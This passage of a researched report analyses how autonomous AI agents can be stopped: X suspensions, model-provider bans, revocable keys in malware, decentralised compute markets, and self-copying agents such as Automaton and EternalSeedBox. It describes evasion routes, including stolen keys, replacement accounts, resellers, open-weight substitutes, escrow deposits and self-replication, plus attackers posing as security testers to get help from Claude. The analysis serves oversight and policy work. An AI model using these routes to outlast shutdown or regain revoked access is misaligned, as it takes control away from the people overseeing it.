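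The jump is good evidence that buyers cared about the accounts, but not of how much the suspension had cost. The end of the lawsuit may also have encouraged buyers, and traders often overreact to news about small tokens. On 15 June, elizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2025) gave the token's price as $0.17. The project later exchanged each old token for six new ones, which makes that price about $0.028 per new token. In November, five months into the suspension, the new token traded at nearly $0.039, more than a third higher. It then lost over 90% before the accounts returned. Something other than X must have caused much of that rise and fall, possibly the exchange of tokens itself.

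A higher token price also helps holders more directly than it helps an agent. Eliza, the project's own trading agent, would have gained from the price jump only through any of the project's tokens in its treasury.

A lawsuit eventually took the project's remaining money, which the suspension had not done. In April 2026 the firm Burwick Law sued on behalf of token holders, alleging that the project had marketed itself as a fund run by an autonomous AI when Walters and other insiders controlled it. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that the team settled in August by handing over its remaining treasury and available funds. Walters called the claim ridiculous but said the company couldn't afford to fight it, so the settlement leaves open who controlled the fund. He declared the token dead and began winding down the foundation behind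 it, but work on the software continues. The holders could reach the money because they had a company and a founder to sue, which they would not have had if the agent's maker were anonymous.

### X removes 42,000 chatbots

X suspended popular AI accounts well before the ElizaOS dispute. Unlock Blockchain reports that in June 2023 X removed Explain This Bob, a GPT-4 bot with more than 400,000 followers and an associated memecoin, after the site's owner, Elon Musk, called it a crypto fraud. The Seers project's agent later lost its account too.

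In July 2026 X removed such accounts in bulk, as part of a campaign against automated replies and fake engagement described in The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). Nikita Bier, X's head of product, justified the campaign by calling X's core value "an authentic pulse on humanity". According to Montti's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (2026), X posted live updates on the campaign for 24 hours, and the updates showed the spam changing as X responded to it.

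X still doesn't ban automation, since it sells the API that automated accounts use, but it restricts these accounts with rules like the post limits and phone checks that Spore.fun's agents faced. An agent seems fairly safe if it posts only to its followers, but it is a likely target if it replies to strangers. This is harder on new agents than on famous ones like Truth Terminal, which already has followers, because an unknown agent has few other ways to find any besides replying to strangers.

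The campaign also shows that X is much better placed than Tether or Circle to identify agents, because it sees what an account writes, how often and to whom. It can also act on a suspicion without a court order. But the figure of 42,000 doesn't show how many AI accounts X missed, how many soon came back under other names, or how many belonged to people X mistook for bots. Without those numbers, nobody can work out the chance that X would catch a given agent.

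### Networks that nobody fully controls

When X suspended the ElizaOS team's accounts, the team turned to Farcaster, a social network that registers accounts on a blockchain. On such networks, different parties may store an account's posts, pass them on and run the app in which people read them, whereas X does all of this itself. If one party removes an account, the others may still carry it.

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, a shared set of technical rules. Each account's posts are stored on a server, usually one run by the Bluesky company, which can suspend accounts on its own servers. The account holder can move to another server and keep the same identity and followers if they have kept a copy of the posts and a key that Bluesky doesn't control. Bluesky can still hide the account in its own app, where most of the audience is, but other apps can keep showing it. Techdirt's *X Kills Nitter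 And Xcancel, The Last Ways To Read Tweets* (2026) notes that there are many independent ways to read Bluesky posts. X, by contrast, sent legal demands in August 2026 to two services that let people read its posts elsewhere, and both shut down.

Nostr goes further by making an account just a pair of keys, like a cryptocurrency wallet. The holder signs each post and sends it to any servers, called relays, that accept it. A relay can refuse or delete posts, but it can't cancel the key or stop other relays from carrying the posts. With Nostr, tee_hee_he's makers wouldn't have needed their elaborate handover, because a program in a TEE could have generated its own key and no person would ever have had access to the account.

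Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents to post on, is an ordinary website with none of these forms of decentralisation. Its owner can delete any account.

| Network | Who can remove an account | Who can hide it | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | X | Hundreds of millions of people |
| Bluesky | The server that stores the account, though the holder may be able to move | Each app, including Bluesky's own | Tens of millions of registered accounts |
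| Farcaster | No company can delete the blockchain registration | Each app, and the servers that carry posts | Far smaller, and mostly interested in crypto |
| Nostr | Nobody can cancel the key | Each relay and each app | Small, and hard to count because keys are free |
| Moltbook | Its owner | Its owner | Mostly other agents |

An agent can generally reach fewer people on networks where accounts are harder to remove. Eliza Labs similarly argued in its complaint that Bluesky and Meta's Threads didn't yet have enough users to compete with X (Agraz, 2025, in *Eliza Labs Sues X Corp, Alleging Fraud and Antitrust Violations*). The company needed that argument to show that X had a monopoly, but its behaviour suggests that it also believed the argument. It described Farcaster as a backup, not a replacement, and after six months there Walters was still writing about repairing his "relationship with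 the evil empire".

Farcaster's position then weakened. In January 2026 the company that created it handed the network to Neynar, a firm that supplies tools to Farcaster developers. On 26 January, a newsletter in Fortune's *Crypto* section cited a crypto social network's failure in asking whether blockchains are good for anything besides finance. Farcaster kept running under its new owner, which counts in favour of the design because it shows that accounts on a blockchain can outlast the company that set them up. But the design can't supply readers or guarantee that someone will keep paying to maintain the app that most of the remaining readers use.

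Even a small audience of crypto enthusiasts may be valuable to an agent, since they are the people most likely to buy its token. But a post on Moltbook, however many agents read it, brings in no income unless those agents have money and a reason to spend it.

### How long a silenced agent can last

Suspension by itself doesn't stop an agent. The program keeps running, its wallet still works, and it can still call its model. But it loses access to people, and whether that eventually stops it depends on how much of its income comes from them.

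Suppose that the agent earning $200 a week gets all of that income from followers on X, and that after a suspension it keeps a share a of its income by moving to another network. With weekly costs of $168 and savings of B dollars, its money lasts for

T = B / (168 − 200a) weeks

The agent breaks even only if it keeps at least 84% of its income (a ≥ 0.84). If it kept 5%, it would lose $158 a week, and savings of $1,000 would run out in a little over six weeks. It would need about $4,600 to get through a 29-week suspension, the length of the one ElizaOS faced.

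Many small agents don't have that much, so a long suspension could shut them down. A new account would end the shortfall early if the agent's followers could find it, but the agent may again need a human helper to open one, because X can ask for a phone number. An agent like tee_hee_he, which is locked in a TEE, is worse off because nobody can give it a new login unless its code allows it.

Suspension protects the public more than these figures suggest, because it takes effect before the money runs out. An agent that promotes a fraudulent token does harm by reaching buyers, so suspending its account prevents much of that harm even if the program runs for years afterwards. Suspension does almost nothing against an agent that breaks into computers or moves stolen money, because such an agent needs no followers and probably never opened an account.

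## Model providers that revoke access

An agent that breaks into computers needs a model to choose its next step, even though it may not need followers. If it uses a hosted model, the company that runs the model can cut it off between any two actions. Model providers can usually read what an agent is planning. They also ban customers on their own judgement, whereas Circle waited for a court order in the Drift case. But a banned customer can often come back under another name or switch to a model to which nobody can revoke access.

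### What a provider can see and switch off

To use a hosted model, a customer opens an account, adds a payment method and creates an API key. The agent's harness sends this key with every request, and the provider's servers check it before running the model. Each request also contains the agent's instructions and recent history, so the provider can normally read the agent's plans even if the agent keeps its memory hidden inside a TEE. The provider also sees how many requests arrive, which network address they come from and who pays for them.

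Software does most of the monitoring for misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* reports that the company also gets leads from its enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their text. This protects confidential work but makes misuse harder to investigate.

Once a provider revokes a key, its servers reject the next request, so the agent loses its model within seconds. The agent can then no longer choose new actions, but the harness keeps running, and so does anything the agent has already started, such as a scheduled payment or a program on someone else's computer. A customer can create another key from the same account, so revoking one key mainly helps when that key was stolen. Banning the account disables all its keys.

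Intermediaries make it harder to identify the agent. OpenRouter, which supplied tee_hee_he's text, passes on requests from many customers, so the company running the model may not know whose request it is answering. Cutting off OpenRouter would also cut off all its other customers, so the company generally has to ask OpenRouter to identify the agent's account. Qu and colleagues point out that OpenRouter also accepts cryptocurrency, so an agent doesn't need a bank account to use it.

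### Ten days in September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

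The hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The sustained activity eventually exposed them. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second.

Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. In its examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find a weakness and get into a system, and two to six hours to copy and sort a database. An account that stayed active for all ten days would have had time to copy and sort 40 databases one after another, at six hours each. Some delay may have been useful, because banning one account immediately could have warned the group before Anthropic found the others. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so we don't know how much time the hackers had in total.

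The bans could not undo the break-ins. Anthropic found signs that the group had already handed its access to some victims' systems to other teams, who no longer needed Claude. Claude had also kept detailed notes that would have helped another operator continue. The victims had to remove the intruders, and Anthropic could help by warning them because its records showed whom the group had attacked. Those warnings may have done as much good as the bans.

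### Stolen keys and second accounts

Several later attackers kept their access for longer or soon regained it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Some of the attackers used other customers' keys. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties and media, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The keys' owners paid for the activist's requests, which were harder to spot because they were mixed in with the owners' own. A provider's identity checks don't help much against stolen keys, because the account belongs to a genuine business.

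Other banned customers opened new accounts. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave life-science researchers access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The operator returned within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks. Anthropic also alleges that the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material, and that it quickly moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first.

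Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for May 2026 describes the same problem. Hackers linked to China were using or trying out software that registers accounts automatically and pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Losing one account hardly matters to someone with such a pool.

A simple formula shows what a provider can gain by acting faster. If an account lasts L days before a ban and its replacement takes G days, the customer has access for this share of the time:

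L / (L + G)

With L = 21 and G = 3, the share is 87.5%. Doubling the replacement time reduces it only to about 78%, but catching each account within a day reduces it to 25%. If the customer has spare accounts ready, G is close to zero and the share stays close to 100% until the spares run out. It therefore makes sense to find all of an organisation's accounts and ban them together, as Anthropic tries to do.

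Providers can also warn one another. A China-based studio used Claude to write as more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and told the other companies what it had found.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they don't show how often banned customers return, and many may give up.

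### Buying access from a reseller

A banned customer can also buy access from someone else. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to hosted ones.

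Resellers make a ban less precise. One reseller account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Banning the account would cut off all of them, but the provider may never learn who they were, and each could go to another reseller.

The buyers take a risk too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude" that connected buyers to a different model, and the group's software stole their login details. An agent that bought from such a seller would be sending its plans, and perhaps its passwords, to criminals. If the seller's software could read the key to the agent's wallet, the agent could lose its money as well as its access to a model.

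### Malware with a key inside

Some malicious programs call a hosted model while they run on a victim's device. The model can write new commands each time, which makes the program harder for antivirus software to recognise. However, the model's provider can revoke the program's access. The examples below come mainly from Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) and its May 2026 report.

| Program | What it uses a model for | How it reaches the model | Known use |
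|---|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | Writing ransomware or code for remote control | OpenAI's GPT-4 | No evidence of use against victims |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewriting its own code | Gemini, with a key in the program | In testing |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writing commands that collect documents | A Qwen model hosted through Hugging Face, probably with stolen credentials | Russian state-backed hackers used it against Ukraine |
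| QUIETVAULT | Searching for passwords and keys | AI tools already on the victim's computer | Used in real attacks |
| PROMPTSPY | Choosing taps and swipes on an infected phone | Gemini, with a replaceable key | Google found no apps containing it in its app store |

One version of PROMPTFLUX prompted Gemini every hour to rewrite the whole program, keeping the same API key in each rewrite. Revoking that key would have cut off every copy from Gemini, however different the copies looked. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the program. This probably saved few victims, if any, because PROMPTFLUX couldn't yet break into a device or network. Revocation also wouldn't have stopped the parts that didn't need a model, such as the code that tried to copy the program to other drives.

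The designers of PROMPTSPY seem to have learned from this weakness. Its operators can send a new Gemini key to phones that are already infected, so revoking the old key only interrupts the malware. Sending a new key requires a working control server, which gives defenders another target. QUIETVAULT has no key of its own, so a provider could stop its searches only by cutting off the victim's access.

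Researchers at the security company SentinelOne looked for more such programs by searching for embedded keys. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes their search through a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* explains that most of the files were harmless software whose developers had exposed their keys, but thieves could find those keys too.

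MalTerminal, which the same researchers discovered, has a different weakness. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it calls an API address that OpenAI marked for retirement in November 2023. Once a provider closes that address, the program can't reach its model, even if nobody has noticed that it is malicious. PROMPTFLUX was less vulnerable to such closures because it requested whichever version of its Gemini model was current.

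Security Affairs says this malware is fragile because a provider can revoke its keys. That is true of malware with one fixed key, but nobody appears to have published measurements of infected devices before and after a revocation. An agent with its own money is less fragile than most of this malware because it may be able to buy another key.

### When the wrong customer loses access

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that in the second half of 2025 the company banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. The bans averaged nearly 8,000 a day, so software must have made most of the decisions.

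Anthropic therefore admitted a mistake in about 0.1% of its bans, or 3.3% of the appeals. It probably made more than 1,700 mistakes, because some wrongly banned people won't have appealed. If 3.3% of all the bans were wrong, about 47,000 people or businesses lost access unfairly. That estimate may be too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, or too low, because Anthropic judges the appeals itself.

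A mistaken ban annoys a casual user, but it could leave a company that has built its product on Claude unable to serve its customers until its appeal succeeds. Revoking a stolen key also interrupts the business that owns it, although the owner can usually replace the key quickly.

Security researchers are especially at risk of being refused along with attackers. The hackers in the 2025 campaign posed as security testers, and Google describes others who got help from Gemini by claiming to be in a hacking competition. The same requests would have been legitimate from a real tester or competitor. If providers respond by refusing more of these requests, they will also refuse more people who fix software.

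Most banned accounts probably have nothing to do with autonomous agents. In June 2026, Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. It selected accounts that it had enough detail to analyse. A provider would have much less reason to act against an agent that sells books and merely resists shutdown. GitHub banned sami, but Anthropic apparently kept serving the agent throughout the twelve weeks of OpenLife.

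### What an agent could use instead

A strict provider can lose a customer without stopping the customer's activity, because the easiest substitute is usually another hosted model. The life-science platform automatically sent a competitor the requests that Claude would refuse. The Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu moved to an older Claude model and a rival's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

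An open-weight model is a more lasting substitute, because its developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The best ones trail the best hosted models by some months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one index on 3 December. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% by removing material about cyberattacks from its training, but the lower score was still far above its predecessor's 33%.

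The hardware needed depends mainly on the model's size. A model with N billion parameters, stored at b bits each, needs about

N × b / 8 gigabytes

of memory for the parameters alone. At 4 bits, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that PROMPTSTEAL used needs about 16 gigabytes, which a good desktop computer can supply. A model with a trillion parameters, the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2 from 2025, needs about 500 gigabytes. That normally means a server with several expensive AI chips. If such a server has eight chips and each rents for $2 an hour, an invented but plausible price, the agent would pay $2,688 a week. The earlier example agent earns $200.

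Most small agents could therefore afford a large open-weight model only by sharing it with other customers through another hosting company. PROMPTSTEAL also used an open-weight model, but reached it through Hugging Face, which could have revoked the program's credentials.

Some hosts would find it harder to revoke an agent's access. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, point to Venice.ai, which sells the use of open-weight models for cryptocurrency and doesn't require an account. They conclude that an agent can already buy its own model calls. That seems right, but Venice.ai is still a company that could close, filter requests or refuse payments from a known wallet. It would have trouble recognising an agent that came back with a new wallet.

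A substitute may also depend on the provider that the agent has just lost. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests over ten days, mostly to Claude Opus, and presented the answers as Kimi's. It accuses another Chinese company, DeepSeek, of something similar. Anthropic competes with both companies, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, an agent that switched from Claude to one of these services may still have been using Claude. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) found the same kind of dependence in Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to have its own model but relied on commercial ones. Only someone who runs a downloaded model on a machine they control can be sure of avoiding this dependence.

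Weak enforcement can also improve substitute models. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges with Claude that it attributes to Alibaba between May and July 2026, and says Alibaba used Claude's answers to train its Qwen models. If Alibaba publishes the parameters of a model trained this way, later bans can't remove the abilities it learned from Claude.

### When a weaker model is good enough

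Revocation stops an agent completely if it has no substitute model and nobody can give it one. That was true of tee_hee_he, unless its code included a fallback. For most agents, revocation is more likely to cause an interruption or a switch to a weaker model, and how much that matters depends on the task.

The difference between a stronger and a weaker model matters most on long tasks. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time, another gets it right 97% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, they complete five-step tasks 95% and 86% of the time. For hundred-step tasks, the figures are 37% and 5%. Good agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the real gap may be smaller, but losing the better model would still be a serious setback for an agent that runs a business or manages a complicated break-in.

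A provider can limit what a user can do with its models without revoking access. A researcher working on dangerous bird flu strains used only Anthropic's weaker models because safeguards on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judged that the models gave mostly clerical help. The company was assessing its own safeguards, but its judgment is consistent with those models' limited abilities.

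Many attacks don't need the best model. PROMPTSTEAL needed only short commands, which a fairly small model could write. According to CyberScoop, the British agency found the recent attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new, and believed that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. An attacker can also make up for a weaker model by trying more often. If 5% of attempts succeed, twenty attempts produce one success on average.

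Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws is harder. SecurityBrief Asia, summarising Google's September 2026 research, reports that attackers were using both commercial and open-weight models to look for flaws, but Google had not yet seen them automate the whole process against real targets. By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described a shift to autonomous attacks, so keeping the best models away from attackers may not offer protection for long.

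Ordinary posting needs a much less capable model. Truth Terminal became famous with a retrained version of Llama, and OpenLife's nyx ran on a local model. A ban could make an agent like these easier to keep running. At the earlier estimate of 48 cents a day, electricity for a small local model costs about $3.36 a week. If the agent that earns $200 a week lost 90% of its income after switching, it would still have $20 a week to cover this, provided somebody had already bought the computer.

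## Decentralised markets for computing power

An agent has to rent a computer if its maker hasn't bought it one, and most cloud companies require a name and a credit card. On a decentralised compute market, anyone with cryptocurrency can rent from one of many independent owners. Hu and Long write that anybody, even a smart contract, can buy this kind of computing "without an account, a company, or a jurisdiction consenting". Some of these markets don't require an account, but every machine is in some country and has an owner who must agree to run the job.

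### From an order to a running job

Akash, which opened in 2020, is an auction in which the sellers compete. The renter writes a file that names the program to run, the processors and memory it needs, and the most the renter will pay. The renter's software posts this order on Akash's blockchain along with a deposit. Owners of suitable machines, called providers, bid on the order, and the renter picks one, usually by price, location or reputation.

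Accepting a bid creates a lease, which the blockchain records. The renter's software then sends the details of the job directly to the provider, whose machine downloads the program and starts it. The deposit stays in escrow, an account that neither side can empty at will, and the provider earns a small amount from it with each new block, which is added every few seconds. The lease ends when either side closes it or the deposit runs out. The renter gets back whatever the provider hasn't earned.

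Paying by deposit makes an agent harder to stop in two ways. A deposit of $450 covers 30 days at $15 a day, so if Circle froze the agent's wallet the next day, the machine would probably keep running for most of a month. If the provider closed the lease after two days, the agent would still have $420 to spend on another provider and would lose little more than the time it takes to move.

The blockchain also helps investigators, because leases are public. Someone who knows the address an agent rents from can list every provider it uses and write to all of them. An agent could use a different address for each lease, but it would have to fund each one, and those transfers are usually public too.

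### Who can end the job

A provider on Akash can close a lease or switch off the machine without anyone's permission. On an ordinary lease, it can also read the machine's memory, so it could take an agent's wallet key stored there and spend the agent's money. Phala's cloud, which hosts the Spore.fun agents, prevents this by running jobs in trusted execution environments (TEEs), whose memory the machine's owner can't read. But the owner can still cut the power, and customers rent from a single company, Phala, which can end the service.

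| | Akash | Phala's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machine | Can end the job, and can normally read it | Can end the job but not read it |
| Company behind the main interface | Overclock Labs can refuse someone the use of its website, but the renter can deal with the blockchain directly | Phala can close the account and stop the job |
| Data centre | Can cut off the power or the connection | Can cut off the power or the connection |
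| Holders of the network's token | Can vote to change the market's software, which is too slow for stopping one job | Little or no role in an ordinary hosting account |

An agent has to choose between many hosts that can read its secrets and one company that can't. To keep its secrets and still spread across many unconnected owners, it would need sealed machines from those owners, and far fewer owners have the right hardware.

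Phala can apply one set of terms of use to all its customers. On Akash, Overclock Labs can set terms for its website and each provider can set terms for its own machines, but no moderator approves orders for the whole market. Neither network seems to have published a count of the jobs it has removed for abuse, and there is no well-known case of either removing an AI agent against its maker's wishes. This lack of cases is weak evidence about how willing they are to remove agents, since most agents so far have been harmless and few people have complained about them.

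A provider may also depend on a building that another company owns. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes how Bitcoin mining companies now rent their sites to AI companies. In the simplest arrangement, the AI company brings the computers and the miner supplies the building, cooling and electricity. Two sellers that look independent on a market could therefore be tenants of the same landlord, and an agent that rented from both would lose access to both if the landlord disconnected them.

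### How many machines there really are

The advertised size of these networks is a poor guide to how many hosts an agent could choose from. Wu reports that the market io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, but that only about 2,000 to 7,000 (0.6% to 2%) are active on a typical day. The larger figure includes old registrations, as well as fake devices that flooded the network in 2024. No independent body monitors the gap between claimed and real capacity.

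Reliable figures on how many owners hold most of the graphics processors also seem to be missing. They would matter more than the total. If sixty providers offer ordinary processors but only three have enough graphics chips for a large model, an agent that runs its own large model has only three possible hosts. According to Wu, most machines are in the richer countries of the OECD, so courts can probably reach their owners more easily.

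The networks earn little from customers. Akash took in about $1 million from leases in the first quarter of 2025, and its dollar revenue fell in the following quarters. The first-quarter income was around $11,000 a day, which equals the whole budget of roughly 740 agents at OpenLife's $15 a day each. A few hundred busy agents would be a noticeable share of such a market, and providers who need the business would want them as customers.

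Some networks keep their prices down by paying providers in newly issued tokens. Wu finds that Chutes, the leading part of the Bittensor network, pays out 20 to 40 times as much in rewards as it earns from customers. Young companies often subsidise growth, as the big cloud companies once did, but an agent that relies on such a network could lose its cheap host because a token's price fell, even if nobody decided to refuse it.

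### Whether the machines are cheap

In late 2025, Akash advertised average savings of 70 to 85% compared with Amazon's cloud. Allen and colleagues warn that the usual measure, dollars per hour for a graphics processor, can be misleading, since people running a model care about how much text it produces per dollar. They found too few direct comparisons of total costs to say when the decentralised networks are cheaper.

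A simple example shows how an advertised saving can shrink. If Amazon charged $4 an hour and a provider on a market charged $1, the saving would be 75%. But if the cheaper machine produced text half as fast and interruptions ruined a fifth of its work, the same output would cost

1 / (0.5 × 0.8) = $2.50

and the saving would be under 40%. These numbers are invented, and the true ones could be better or worse. Allen and colleagues want outsiders to measure the networks' speed and reliability, and they point out that a provider may lie about its hardware.

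Even if the discount is real, a small agent couldn't afford to run one of the largest models by itself. An 85% reduction would cut the earlier estimate for eight AI chips from $2,688 to $403 a week, which is still twice what the example agent earns. The agent could afford a cheap machine that runs a small model, or one that only runs the harness and calls a hosted model. The hosted model's provider can still cut the agent off.

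Running a finished model suits these markets better than training one, because training usually needs fast connections between many chips. Allen and colleagues mention that 16 high-end chips are enough to serve DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, and they think slow connections needn't prevent machines from sharing such work. But dividing one model among several owners makes it easier to stop, since each owner holds a part the model needs. If each of four owners independently has a 0.2 probability of refusing in a given month, the chance of losing the model is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If each owner instead ran a complete copy, the chance of losing all four would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, but the copies would cost four times as much.

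Ordinary cloud services also fail. An Amazon outage in October 2025 knocked Coinbase and several other crypto companies offline within minutes, while the blockchains themselves kept running.

### Automaton: an agent meant to pay for its own machine

On 17 February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen announced Automaton, free software for an AI agent that buys its own computing power and stops when it can't pay. The project's documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, describes it as the first AI that can support itself, copy itself and develop without human help.

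When it first starts, the program creates an Ethereum wallet, uses it to get an API key, and begins following its creator's initial instruction. It monitors its balance as it works. When money is short, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks. When money is nearly gone, it uses its model as little as possible while it looks for income, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can rent another machine, fund a new wallet and start a child agent there.

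The agents run on Conway Cloud, a service from the same developers. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) reports that the service sells servers and model calls for stablecoins without asking for an account or proof of identity. An agent can therefore rent a machine there with only a wallet. But Conway Cloud is not a market of independent owners. Wen wrote in the documentation about buying more physical servers for it, and whoever controls those servers can switch them off.

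The agents also get their models through Conway. The documentation lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5, and the first three are hosted models whose makers can refuse a customer. *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, an anonymous post on the site of the crypto exchange OKX, says that requests go through Conway's own closed server, which holds the keys for all the models and checks the payments. The post is a weak source, but this would explain how an agent with no account at Anthropic or OpenAI can use their models. If the post is right, Anthropic could withdraw Claude from every Automaton on Conway Cloud by banning one customer, Conway.

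| What an Automaton needs | Who supplies it | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Conway Cloud | Conway, or the companies that supply its servers |
| Model | Conway, passing on requests to other companies' models | Conway, and each model's provider |
| Money | USDC, in the one detailed account by a user | Circle, by freezing the wallet |
| New versions of the code | GitHub | GitHub, and whoever controls the project there |

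Conway also had to pay conventional companies in ordinary money. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview two days after the launch, Wen was buying server credits $1,000 at a time, the agents were using them up within minutes, and Wen had reached the limit on several personal credit cards. The agents didn't have to provide a name or a card because Wen had provided both for all of them. This makes Conway convenient for agents but easy to cut off, because a card company or server supplier needs to refuse only one person.

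Wen's claim that thousands of agents were running is based on how many were checking GitHub for updates. A check shows that a copy of the program is running, but not that it has earned anything. Christopher wrote the next day that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at a meaningful scale. The public register of agents doesn't resolve this either, because although automatons register on Base under the ERC-8004 standard, Xiong and colleagues don't count them separately. They also found that 37% of all registrations on Base never received a descriptive file, and that agents without one after the first day rarely got one later.

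The most detailed report of a running Automaton is unverified. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, by Tiphis, is written in the voice of "Fortune Cat", an agent that had been on Conway Cloud for over 230 hours, a little under ten days. The agent paid in USDC and had about $7.61 of credit left. That would last about 12 hours at OpenLife's $15 a day, though Fortune Cat used a cheap model and may have cost less to run. The post lists ways to earn money and asks readers for tips, but does not state Fortune Cat's income.

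All 371 of the child agents it had started had stopped running. They were temporary workers, and the post recommends giving a worker no more than four hours for a task. About 1.6 workers were started per hour over 230 hours, so if each ran for four hours, only about six were running at a time. Rapid copying didn't create a lasting population. According to the post, workers often failed because of network problems, timeouts or a lack of credit, and giving them too little money made them stop early.

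An agent is meant to shut down when it can't pay, but the software includes a command that lets its creator add money, so an agent with no income can keep running as long as someone funds it. The running agent can't edit its "immutable" rules against harming or deceiving people, but the licence lets anyone change the code and release a version without those rules.

Wen argues that building such agents in the open is safer, because people can watch how they develop. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI. Wen has a point as long as the agents stay on Conway Cloud, where one company can count and stop them. The point weakens as other hosts accept agents on the same terms, which Wen hopes will happen.

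### Getting past the identity check

In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering the steps a model would need to copy itself onto new machines. The models it tested could rent machines from cloud companies and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but in only 9 when given the hardest tasks in each group. The institute concluded that no model could yet replicate by itself in practice.

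Models have improved a lot since then. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* found in 2026 that they could copy themselves without human help, and a model that hacks into a machine can use it without showing identification. In October, Anthropic researchers warned that small models might soon be able to spread by themselves across insecure household devices, though current ones were still unreliable (International Business Times UK, *Anthropic Warns AI 'Worms' Could Soon Spread on Their Own*, 2026). Compute markets can't cut off a hijacked device, because the model isn't renting it from them. The device's owner can unplug it, but only after noticing that something is wrong.

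Identity checks also work only where somebody carries them out. RepliBench's reassuring finding about ordinary clouds applies much less to a market that requires only a wallet. For an agent on Akash or Conway Cloud, the main barrier is money. Andon Labs' businesses lost money even with a bank account and a debit card, so in late 2026 money was probably a stronger barrier than the identity check.

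Even if more hosts stop asking for names, they can still watch for unusual patterns of automated renting, as Qu and colleagues suggest. A single company can easily spot a customer that opens a new server every time an old one closes, but this is much harder when the servers belong to a dozen owners who don't share information.

### Servers that rent their own successors

Nobody seems to have tested a self-copying agent on a real compute market, but a simulation comes close. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, built EternalSeedBox, a group of servers that share freely licensed videos. It uses fixed rules instead of a language model. Every 12 hours, each server extends its lease, starts a child server or does nothing. A server with less than two days left sends its bitcoin to the richest known server and waits for its lease to end.

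The program was written for SporeStack, a marketplace that sells servers for bitcoin. For the test, Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the same code against a private copy of the Bitcoin network and an imitation of SporeStack, and sped up time.

In one run, the first server received €10,000 and no server earned anything afterwards. The group grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and the last one expired on day 153. A server cost €98 for 30 days, so the money could have run one server for about 3,060 days, or more than eight years. Divided among 33 servers, it paid for about 93 days each, close to the median lifespan of 90 days. Without income, copying protects against the loss of a host but doesn't increase the total server time the money can buy, and the money runs out much sooner.

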